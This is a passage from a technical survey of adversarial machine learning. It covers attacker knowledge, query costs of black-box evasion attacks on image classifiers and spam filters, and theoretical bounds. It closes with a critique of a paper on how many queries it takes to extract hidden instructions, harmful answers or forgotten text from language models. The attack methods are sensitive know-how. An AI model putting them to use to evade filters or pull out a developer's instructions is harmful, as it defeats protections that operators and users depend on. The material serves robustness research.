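*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives some support to the claims about knowledge and freedom. It describes an attacker by the input features they know about, the learning algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and their leverage, meaning the features they can change. Security companies often keep their features secret rather than their algorithms. For example, a commercial malware detector might have a publicly known design but combine known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as the program's reputation score.

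An attacker who doesn't know about the reputation score has to build a surrogate model without it, and so misjudges how well an attack will work on the real detector. If the attacker knows about the score but cannot change it, it may cancel out the effect of everything they do change, in which case they have to alter more of the other features. When Suciu and colleagues restricted an existing attack in these ways, it became less effective than earlier tests had suggested.

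A poisoning attack designed for these restrictions worked on four different applications, so the older attack's poor results came partly from its having been designed for a better-informed attacker. Running an attack built for one threat model under a more realistic one tends to exaggerate how much realism weakens attacks. Designing a new attack gives a fairer comparison but takes more work.

In most experiments, researchers can study only attacks they can find, but mathematical proofs don't have this limit. Garg and colleagues proved that there are attacks nobody can compute, and certification methods can prove that a given input has no adversarial examples within some distance. Such proofs cover a limited range of cases. Garg and colleagues note that an input changed by more than the certified distance can still fool a classifier while looking the same to a person.

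The conclusion combines claims about how strong the attacks are, how much effort they take, and how much can be inferred when they fail. Only the claim about strength has a simple proof, and it holds only under certain conditions.

### What is certain

Let A and B be two sets of attacks on the same model, with every attack in A also in B. Let s(a) be the success of attack a, measured in the same way for both sets. Then

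max s(a) over a in A ≤ max s(b) over b in B.

If a set of attacks B contains every attack in a set A, the best attack in B is at least as good as the best attack in A, because the best attack in A is also in B. For example, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 4 levels can do no better than one who can change each by up to 8.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge if an attack is defined as a complete plan for turning whatever the attacker learns into an input. An attacker who learns more can ignore the extra information and follow the plan of one who learns less. The reasoning also applies to the resources needed to run a finished attack, since the successful attack that uses the fewest resources in A is also available in B.

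The two sides of the inequality can be equal, because taking away an ability that the best attack doesn't use has no effect on its success.

The inequality also concerns the best attacks that exist, which may be better than any that have been found. Suppose the best attack in B succeeds 90% of the time, but the available search finds only one that succeeds 60% of the time. If A is small enough to search completely and its best attack succeeds 80% of the time, the weaker attacker will have the higher measured success rate. The inequality would still hold, because the lower rate for B would be the result of a poor search.

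For the same reason, a proof that B contains no successful attack also applies to A. A failed search through B does not rule out a successful attack in A, because the search may have missed attacks that belong to both sets.

The inequality doesn't apply when a realistic attacker loses some powers and gains others. For example, one attacker may be able to change every pixel of a photograph by up to 8 levels, while another can put a sticker of any colour on a stop sign. The sticker affects fewer pixels but can change them much more. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so either could include the better attack.

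### Smaller sets can be easier to search

The inequality does not cover how hard it is to find an attack, because that depends on the whole set of options and how the attacker can search it. Suppose an attacker can make exactly one of 1,000 permitted edits to a file. They can try them all with at most 1,000 queries, without gradients or scores. If every edit fails, they have proved that no permitted attack works.

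If each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture can rise or fall by up to 8 whole levels, each value has 17 options and the picture has 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible versions, a number with about 185,000 digits. Gradients often make it easy to find a successful attack among them, but nobody could search them all. The attacker with 1,000 edits has far less freedom, but a complete search takes less computation and is more informative if it fails.

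The advantage disappears quickly if the attacker can combine edits. There are 499,500 ways to choose two edits out of 1,000 and about 166 million ways to choose three. If any combination is allowed, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to search exhaustively. The attacker can't directly follow a gradient either, because each edit is either made or not made. The claim that less freedom makes searching harder is most plausible for sets like this one, which are too large to search completely and have no smooth path between options.

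Giving the attacker more freedom can likewise make an impossible search easy. In the signature construction, a polynomial-time attacker fails because the budget is too small to replace the public key. Without that limit, the attacker could generate their own key pair, alter x to fool the old classifier, sign the result and attach the new public key. They would only have to search for a change that fools the old classifier, which may be easy.

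Researchers use this effect when they solve a relaxation, a version of a problem with its constraints loosened to make it easier. For example, pixel values in a stored image are whole numbers, but an attack can treat them as continuous during the search and round them at the end. Looser constraints do not always help. The adversary in Christiano's thought experiment can already submit any text, so more freedom over the input would not make the factors easier to find.

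### "Knows less" is only a partial order

The argument for a conflict also depends on being able to tell which of two attackers knows less. To make this comparison, Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose representing each source of information as an oracle, which takes a query and returns information. Roughly, one oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can work out the second's replies from the first's.

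An attacker with the model's parameters can run the model to compute its scores, and an attacker with the scores can find the highest-scoring label. Parameters therefore dominate scores, and scores dominate labels. Similarly, knowing the exact architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) dominates knowing only a list of possible architectures. Scores and architecture are not comparable, since knowing one does not give an attacker the other.

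Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw these relations as Hasse diagrams, in which lines connect each oracle to those it dominates. They make separate diagrams for knowledge of the model, the data, the training method and the defence. The result is a partial order, so some pairs of attackers have no ranking. For example, an attacker who sees only labels but can send queries cannot be ranked against one who has the training data but cannot query the model, and calling both "black-box" hides this.

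Ranking by the number of queries is simpler if everything else stays the same. Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum, because an attacker with unlimited queries would learn exactly how the model responds to every input. That is enough for their attacker, who has unlimited computing power, but a real attacker would still have to turn those responses into something they could search efficiently.

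Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared published results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to see how attack success varied with the attacker's knowledge. The attacks below counted as successful if they made an undefended classifier give any wrong answer.

| What the attacker knows or can see | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 95.6% to 100% |
| Scores | 98.5% |
| Labels | 99.5% |
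| Possible architectures, training data and training method, with no queries | 72.4% to 93.5% |

The last row leaves out an attack with a 19.1% success rate, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum set aside because it had so few results. The label-only attack did as well as those with full access to the parameters. But the attacks targeted different models and measured the size of a change in different ways, so this doesn't show that the extra knowledge is useless. When nearly every attack succeeds, extra knowledge also can't raise the success rate much. A white-box attack averaged only 68.5% on defended classifiers, but the comparison included no label-only attack on them.

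The table also omits the number of queries, so an attacker who sees only labels may have needed many more of them to reach the same success rate. An attacker clearly has less information with scores than with parameters, and less again with labels, so researchers can measure how much harder each loss of information makes the attack.

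## How losing access to gradients raises the cost of an attack

An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute the gradient with one backward pass. An attacker with only score or label access must query the model, either to reconstruct the gradient from its outputs or to search for an adversarial input without it. For a linear model, one can calculate exactly how many queries this takes.

### A linear example

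Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most 0.03. If they know the weights, they move every input by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.0. If they pick the signs at random, the typical shift is only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03, and half the time the score falls.

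An attacker who can see the scores of a linear model with 10,000 input features can recover all its weights exactly with 10,001 queries. The attacker submits the original input and then 10,000 copies, each with a different feature changed. For each copy, the change in score divided by the change in the feature is that feature's weight. The attacker then knows as much as someone with white-box access and can attack other inputs without any more queries, because a linear model has the same weights everywhere.

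Often the attacker doesn't need the full shift. Suppose a shift of 0.3 would change the model's answer. Each weight the attacker knows adds 0.0003 to the shift, so measuring weights one at a time would take about 1,000 queries. The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all 10,000 inputs at once, in a random pattern of small increases and decreases, and measuring the change in score. If the score rises, the pattern matches the signs of slightly more than half the weights. The attacker multiplies each pattern by the change in score it caused and adds up the results. After about 160 patterns, the signs of this sum match the signs of the weights about 55% of the time, which is enough for a shift of 0.3.

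### Estimating a neural network's gradient

A neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so the attacker has to keep estimating it. The direct method is called finite differences. The attacker computes the loss from the probabilities in each reply, raises one input value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

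where eᵢ is a change to the i-th value alone. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*ZOO*, 2017) did this calculation for Inception-v3, an image classifier that takes slightly larger pictures, and got 536,406 queries per gradient. At 20 milliseconds per query, each gradient would take about three hours, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of them. They therefore updated a few values at a time, concentrated on the pixels most likely to matter, and searched fewer dimensions. This made the attack feasible, but *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that attacking an ImageNet classifier still took hundreds of thousands of queries.

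The random patterns from the linear example also work here. The attacker picks n random directions, measures how steeply the loss rises along each, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results to estimate the gradient. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which applies this method to software that reads text in images, notes that each direction takes two queries, whatever the size of the image. However, the same number of directions gives a worse estimate for a larger image.

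One can measure an estimate's accuracy by the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For n random directions in d dimensions,

cosine ≈ √(n / (n + d + 1)).

This is because a single random direction captures, on average, 1/d of the gradient's squared length. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) uses this fact in its proofs. When n is much smaller than d, n directions capture about n/d. For the 224 by 224 picture, 100 directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.026. Raising the cosine to 0.1 takes about 1,500 directions, and 0.5 takes about 50,000.

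### Why rough estimates are enough

A cosine of 0.026 means that the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A small step along the estimate raises the loss about 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. The rest of the movement is sideways, which has little effect on the loss but uses up some of the perturbation budget.

Over many steps, the parts of each step that follow the gradient add up, while the parts perpendicular to it mostly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same, 100 steps with 100 directions each would move the image in an overall direction whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.25, the same as for a single estimate from 10,000 directions. Taking many steps still helps because the attacker can follow the gradient as it changes and stop as soon as the model makes a mistake.

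Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate a gradient estimate has to be for an attack to work. They ran a one-step attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. They gave the attack the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of all the signs were right. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of the pictures. In the linear example, 60% correct signs would produce a shift of 0.6, a fifth of the maximum. Undefended image classifiers are so easy to fool, at least with a budget this large, that an attack can succeed even when most of the budget is wasted.

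Attackers can also use what they already know about gradients. Ilyas and colleagues showed that random-direction estimates are close to the best possible if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But the gradients at successive steps of an attack typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can treat a block of pixels as one. Using blocks of 8 by 8 pixels reduces the number of dimensions from 150,528 to 2,352, and 100 random directions then give a cosine similarity of about 0.20 with the block-averaged gradient. Averaging loses some of the gradient's detail, but the attacker still benefits unless nearly all of that detail is lost.

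Using both kinds of knowledge cut the attack's failure rate against Inception-v3 to 4.6% of pictures, from 22.2% with the earlier random-direction method. Both methods were limited to 10,000 queries, and any wrong label counted as success. On the pictures that the earlier method could fool, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703.

### The price of less informative replies in 2018

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many more queries an attack needs when the model's replies contain less information. They also attacked Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, but each attack had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is much harder than producing any wrong label.

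| What each reply contains | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the first setting, called query-limited, the attack used projected gradient descent with estimated gradients. Each estimate used a batch of 50 random samples, so its cosine similarity with the true gradient would have been only around 0.01.

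In the second setting, partial information, the attacker can see the probability of the label they want only when it is the top label. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the wanted class, such as a photograph of a dog. It moves this picture towards the original in stages, keeping "dog" as the top label and using the gradient estimates to raise its probability. Ilyas and colleagues used this method to make Google's Cloud Vision service label a picture of skiers as a dog, even though the service returned scores that weren't probabilities and did not publish its list of labels. This was a single demonstration with a larger perturbation budget, 0.1.

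When the model returned only labels, the attack replaced the missing probability by submitting 50 slightly different noisy copies of the picture and counting how many got the wanted label. If nearly all did, the picture was probably well inside the region that the model labels "dog". Each measurement took 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the 54-fold rise between the second and third rows.

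From the first row to the last, the number of queries rose more than 200-fold while the success rate fell by only nine percentage points, although the last row comes from 100 pictures rather than 1,000. One commercial image classifier mentioned in the paper charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with labels only.

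### Following the decision boundary

Rebuilding a score from labels turned out to take many queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) had used labels differently in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Small changes to a correctly classified picture hardly ever change its label, so an attacker who starts there keeps getting the same label and can't tell which direction to search in. Their Boundary Attack instead starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and gradually makes it more like the original picture.

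At each step, the attack moves the picture a little in a random direction without changing its distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer. It keeps the new picture only if the model still misclassifies it. The picture therefore travels along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

The Boundary Attack's final pictures were about as close to the originals as those from the best gradient attacks, but it took far longer to produce them. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the gradient attack DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, while the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes. Those averages come from only 20 pictures and count every query until the attack stopped improving. An attacker who only wanted a change too small to notice could have stopped much sooner. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models that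 recognise brands and celebrities. These were harder to fool, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

The Boundary Attack learns nothing about direction from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected steps as well. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Find the boundary by binary search. The attack tests the point halfway between the misclassified picture and the original, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the position by a factor of a million.
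2. Estimate the boundary's direction. The attack tries small random changes, 100 in the first round and more later, and averages them, reversing those that the model classifies correctly. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the misclassified region.
3. Move in that direction, with a shorter step if the first one leads back to a correct answer.

The second part works only near the boundary, where about half of the random changes land on each side. Further away, nearly all the replies are the same, so the attacker learns very little from them.

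A yes-or-no reply is surprisingly informative at the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, estimating the gradient's direction from such replies takes only π/2 (about 1.57) times as many random changes as estimating it equally accurately from exact slopes. With 100 random changes to a 224 by 224 picture, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.021 with yes-or-no replies and 0.026 with exact slopes. Label-only attacks therefore probably need extra queries less because the replies are coarse than because the attacker must start with a large change and shrink it.

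Chen and colleagues tested their attack on 100 ImageNet pictures. The table converts their median distances into the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

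HopSkipJump did slightly better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A strong white-box attack needed a change of about 0.6 levels to produce a chosen label. HopSkipJump matched this after 10,000 to 15,000 queries when any wrong label counted as success, but had not matched it after 25,000 when it had to produce a chosen label.

The chosen-label results are the fairer comparison with the 2.7 million queries in 2018. When the attack minimised the largest change to any value, the median change for a chosen label was 0.091 after 20,000 queries, still above the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. For any wrong label, the median was already 0.057 after 1,000 queries. Within about a year, label-only attacks had come to need far fewer queries, but mostly when the attacker would accept any wrong label.

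### Searching without a gradient

Some attacks with score access do not estimate the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes the best known of these. The attack begins by adding vertical stripes to the picture, each one pixel wide, with every colour channel at the limit of the perturbation budget. It then picks a square at random and sets each colour channel within it to the upper or lower limit. If this lowers the correct label's score relative to the other labels, the attack keeps the square, and otherwise it discards it. On a 224 by 224 picture, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink as the search continues.

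With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and any wrong label counting as success, the Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every picture the model had classified correctly. It took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. The method from *Prior Convictions* averaged 727 queries on the same model and failed on 1.4% of pictures. Against another classifier, VGG-16, the Square Attack's median was one query, so the initial stripes alone often fooled the model.

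Random search is this efficient because the designers used general knowledge about image classifiers in place of much of the specific knowledge that a gradient would have supplied. These classifiers slide small filters across a picture. A solid square completely covers many filter positions, while the same number of scattered pixels covers few or none. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed scattered pixels with independent random signs, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401.

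The Square Attack can even beat gradient attacks. It did so on Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST classifier when the limit was on the total (Euclidean) size of the change rather than the largest change to any pixel. At one such limit, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts left the classifier with 36.0% accuracy because of gradient masking, while the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%.

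Suya and colleagues, in their *SoK* on black-box attacks, found another case in which the better-informed attacker did worse. They adapted existing methods to services that return scores for only the top few labels. The adapted attacks got the best results so far in that setting, but attacks that used only the top label did better. Extra information cannot make the best possible attack worse, so the likely explanation is that researchers had put much more work into the label-only problem.

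### Small query budgets in 2025 and 2026

Label-only attacks still need far more queries than score-based attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, reports that the strongest of them need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands, and these queries are so similar that a service may notice them. The Square Attack would often stay below the 100 queries that Grosse and colleagues recommend as a target, whereas HopSkipJump would use all 100 on its first estimate of the boundary's direction.

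Much recent work tries to reduce the number of queries that label-only attacks need. Ray search methods pick a direction from the original picture and measure how far the picture has to move that way before the label changes. The attacker can try to reduce this distance step by step, although each measurement needs a binary search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) improves the choice of direction with gradients from surrogate models. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the momentum of earlier steps to predict where the search is heading and estimates the gradient there. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the first method needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods, and the second needed fewer than 13 earlier methods.

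The first few queries matter most when the budget is small. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a starting pattern without querying the target and prove that it is closer to the true gradient signs than a random pattern. Their attack also worked on commercial services, and its advantage over earlier methods was largest at low query budgets. Researchers testing particular applications have begun to select attacks on this basis. For example, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses three label-only attacks, two of them chosen because they do well with few queries.

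Other attacks get their prior knowledge from a trained model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) steers an image generator towards pictures that fool the target, using 360 or 720 queries per picture.

Low query counts on undefended image classifiers depend heavily on a generous perturbation budget. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) allowed a change of only 4 levels out of 255, less than a third of the Square Attack's budget. The attack has score access and goes through the pixels in an order determined using a surrogate model, trying all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colours at each pixel. With at most 20,000 queries, it fooled an ImageNet classifier on 60.0% of pictures, using 13,152 queries on average. This was the best result among the black-box attacks they compared under that budget.

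A white-box version of GreedyPixel, which ranks pixels by the target's gradient, succeeded on every picture. But it had no query limit, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the gradient. The black-box version's limit clearly mattered, because 20,000 queries are enough for only 2,500 pixels. CIFAR-10 pictures have just 1,024 pixels, and on those the black-box version also succeeded every time, with an average of 1,997 queries.

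Text doesn't allow the small changes in value that these image attacks rely on, since a word is either replaced or not, but attackers can still save queries by screening changes before submitting them. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attacks text classifiers using label-only access by replacing words with synonyms. It first finds a version that the model misclassifies, then proposes changes to make it read more like the original. Before querying the model, it rates each proposal by how natural the text is and how often changes at that position have worked before, and discards many of the weak ones.

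*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a model to write the changes. Against classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text. Those 20 queries exclude the ones made during training, when the attacking model learned from the target's probabilities on a large set of examples. As in the linear example, the attacker learns about the target once and can then attack many inputs with few further queries. The paper does not consider the training queries a serious cost because they went to inexpensive models on the researchers' own machines. Someone attacking a paid service would have to buy those queries, or train against a surrogate model and hope that the attack transfers.

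## What is proved about how many queries an attacker needs

The query counts above are for particular attacks. HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the label-only attack of 2018, but neither experiment shows how much further the number could fall. Theorems can put upper and lower bounds on that number. An upper bound comes with an algorithm that always succeeds within a stated number of queries. A lower bound shows that no algorithm, including any not yet invented, can always succeed with fewer than a stated number of queries.

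### Getting past a filter at low cost

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) posed the problem for spam filters and similar detectors. The attacker has label-only access and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one that sells the product best, and each change to it has a cost. The attacker must find a message that passes and costs at most k times as much as the cheapest one that would. Lowd and Meek ask which classifiers allow an algorithm to always do this with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the classifier's description.

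Some classifiers resist every such algorithm. Suppose a filter has n yes-or-no features and blocks everything except two messages. The attacker already has one of them but would much prefer to send the other. Every wrong guess gets the same reply, so the attacker may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ messages, or about 10¹⁵ if there are 50 features. Nobody would use this filter, because it would block almost all legitimate mail.

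Linear classifiers, which many spam filters of the time used, are much easier to evade. If the features can take any numerical value, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the message that passes. When the reply flips, the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the message is almost exactly on the decision boundary.
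3. Move that feature a known distance from the boundary, then find how far each other feature must change to flip the reply. These distances give all the weights relative to the first.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

The attacker can get as close to the lowest possible cost as they like. In the linear example of the previous section, an attacker who could see scores measured each weight with one query, but an attacker who sees only labels needs a binary search for each weight.

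Binary search is impossible if each feature is the presence or absence of a word. Lowd and Meek proved that for such classifiers even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the result is NP-complete, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case. The attacker doesn't need to know this if all changes count equally. They start from the message that passes and try to undo its differences from the ideal message, or to replace two differences with one, keeping each edit if the message still passes. When no such edit works, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary.

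Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove only words on a fixed list.

| Words the attacker could change | Median queries, naive Bayes filter | Median queries, maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

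The messages never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well within the guarantee. The medians exclude the 16.3% of runs against the first filter and the 27.6% against the second in which the attacker never found a word that mattered. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected knowledge of spam to cut the number of queries considerably. Even so, a polynomial number of queries can far exceed the limits that practitioners reported to Grosse and colleagues.

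### Evasion without reconstruction

The attack on numerical features reconstructs the whole classifier before evading it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that this is often unnecessary. They studied detectors for which either the flagged inputs or the harmless ones form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of a typical input. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of an arbitrary convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features, D.

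Suppose the flagged set is convex and the cost of an attack is the sum of the absolute changes to all D features. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input, with 2D corners that each change a single feature. If the detector flags every corner, it also flags every other input in the diamond, because the flagged set is convex, so evasion must cost more than C. If it doesn't flag some corner, that corner is an evading input that costs C. At most 2D queries therefore determine whether evasion is possible at cost C, and a binary search over C finds an attack with nearly the lowest cost.

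If there are 10,000 features and the attacker at first knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000, seven rounds are enough to get within 10% of it, using at most 140,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, here 10,000, so the simple method needs at most 14 times as many queries as the best possible one. The attacker still knows very little about most of the boundary afterward.

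This depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. If the cost is Euclidean distance, the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners to check. However many points the attacker queries, the boundary may come closer to the ideal input somewhere between them. To guarantee a cost within a factor c of the lowest, the attacker needs at least

(c² / (c² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. Even an attacker who would accept double the lowest cost needs about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and more than 10⁶² for 1,000.

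HopSkipJump nevertheless finds small Euclidean changes to pictures with 150,528 values in a few thousand queries. This is compatible with the lower bound, which concerns the least favourable convex set and an attacker who wants a guarantee. HopSkipJump has no guarantee, and the boundaries of image classifiers are not chosen to make it fail. Upper bounds can be just as far from practice. When the harmless set is convex, Nelson and colleagues give a method whose query count grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but comes to about 10²⁰ for 10,000 features.

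Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, found a similar difference between diamonds and balls when they asked how many queries an outside inspector needs to check whether an input has an adversarial example. Suppose the inputs are points on a plane and the classifier divides them with a straight line. If the permitted changes form a diamond, the inspector can check by querying the input and the four corners. If they form a circle, no fixed number of queries is enough, because the line might cut through the circle between two of the queried points. If the inspector may also count adversarial examples up to 1% farther from the input than the circle, 24 queries are enough, one for the input and 23 for the corners of a polygon that fits between the original circle and the slightly larger one.

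Ashtiani and colleagues also considered an attacker who finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. For many classes of classifier, they proved that if this attacker needs only a constant number of queries per input, all within the permitted changes, then a robust classifier can be learned from a modest number of training examples, provided the class contains a perfectly robust one. This works because a classifier that gets all the attacker's queries right has no adversarial examples around the training inputs. Conversely, where robust learning needs much more data, such an attacker must use more than a constant number of queries, though an attacker who misses one input in ten might still need very few.

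### Half the white-box damage

Głuch and Urbanke count an attack as successful if it does at least half the damage a white-box attack could. Their attacker has unlimited computing power but not the training examples, and makes all queries before committing to a rule for altering any input. Because the attacker's computing power is unlimited, a lower bound on the number of queries is due only to missing information, and it also holds for an attacker with an ordinary computer.

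The main theorem rests on a counting argument. With two possible labels, q replies can form at most 2^q different sequences, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose no single rule succeeds against more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the rules together then cover at most a fraction 2^q × p. To succeed with 99% probability, the attacker needs

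q ≥ log₂(0.99 / p).

If the best single rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of the entropy of decision boundaries. An attacker needs more queries when the boundary that training produces is less predictable. With score access, the lower bound from the same argument can be much smaller, because one reply can distinguish many more than two cases.

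They apply the theorem to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel lines, one for each class, and the attacker may move a point by a tenth of the gap between them. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so queries in one place give no information about distant places. If the gap is not too small, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples. However, the proof is for an attacker who must achieve a fraction 1 − λ of the white-box damage, where λ depends on the gap and could be small. The definition requires only half the damage, and the result does not establish the same bound for that goal.

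A classifier that separates the same two lines with a straight boundary is far easier to attack. An attacker can find two points on the boundary with two binary searches, and those points determine the whole boundary, regardless of how many examples the classifier was trained on. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

The other main example is a small neural network whose hidden units square their inputs. It has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres are in d dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment in which such a network, trained on a million examples in 500 dimensions, had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. Moving points by about 0.18 could still fool it on half of all inputs. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers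 to describe, so they expect an attack with roughly d² queries to be possible. Their lower bound is proportional to d, but they proved it only for a simplified model in which the errors fill a single randomly placed cap of a sphere. It is a conjecture that actual networks are at least as hard to attack.

Głuch and Urbanke also proved that accuracy can protect a classifier against attackers with few queries. Let r be its ordinary error rate and a the share of inputs that a white-box attacker could get wrong. If training is at most C × r likely to produce a classifier that errs at any given point near the data, the attacker needs at least

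log₂(a / (3Cr))

queries. With C equal to 1, this gives 64 queries for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and a half of inputs open to attack. But an image classifier that errs on 1% of ordinary pictures, and that a white-box attacker can always fool, gets a lower bound of only about five. Some pictures are also harder than others for almost any classifier, which makes C larger and the bound smaller still.

Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomised defence that at most doubles any classifier's error rate and forces the attacker to make a number of queries proportional to s / (ε√d), where s is the distance between the classes, ε is the perturbation budget and d is the number of input values. For a picture with 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so the guarantee is useful only when the budget is well below 1/388 of the distance between the classes.

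### Counting the bits in a reply

A language model's reply can reveal much more than a single label. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a lower bound that takes this into account. Let T be what the attacker wants to find out and Z what they see in one reply. The mutual information I(Z;T), or I for short, is the average number of bits by which the reply reduces uncertainty about T. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker needs at least

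log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where ε now stands for the probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate.

The researchers compared this formula with attacks on seven language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. The attacks tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had trained the model to forget. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Showing them token scores as well reduced this to about a hundred, and showing them the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

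A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss, and one query reveals it without error. The reply carries one bit and the attacker is certain of the secret, so one query is enough for any ε, but the formula requires ten queries when ε = 1/1,024.

The formula is still wrong when the replies are noisy. Suppose each reply about the coin is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, so that it carries about 0.53 bits. For a failure probability of 0.1%, the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries, but nine are enough because the majority of nine replies is wrong only 0.09% of the time.

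The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the information someone has to their chance of guessing wrongly. For a fair yes-or-no secret and N queries, the inequality gives

N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The right-hand side never exceeds 1, however small ε becomes, because the secret contains only one bit. Kaneko and Baldwin observe that the error term is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). Putting their observation into the inequality gives only N × I > 1 − log₂(1/ε). For small ε the right-hand side is negative, so this places no limit on N.

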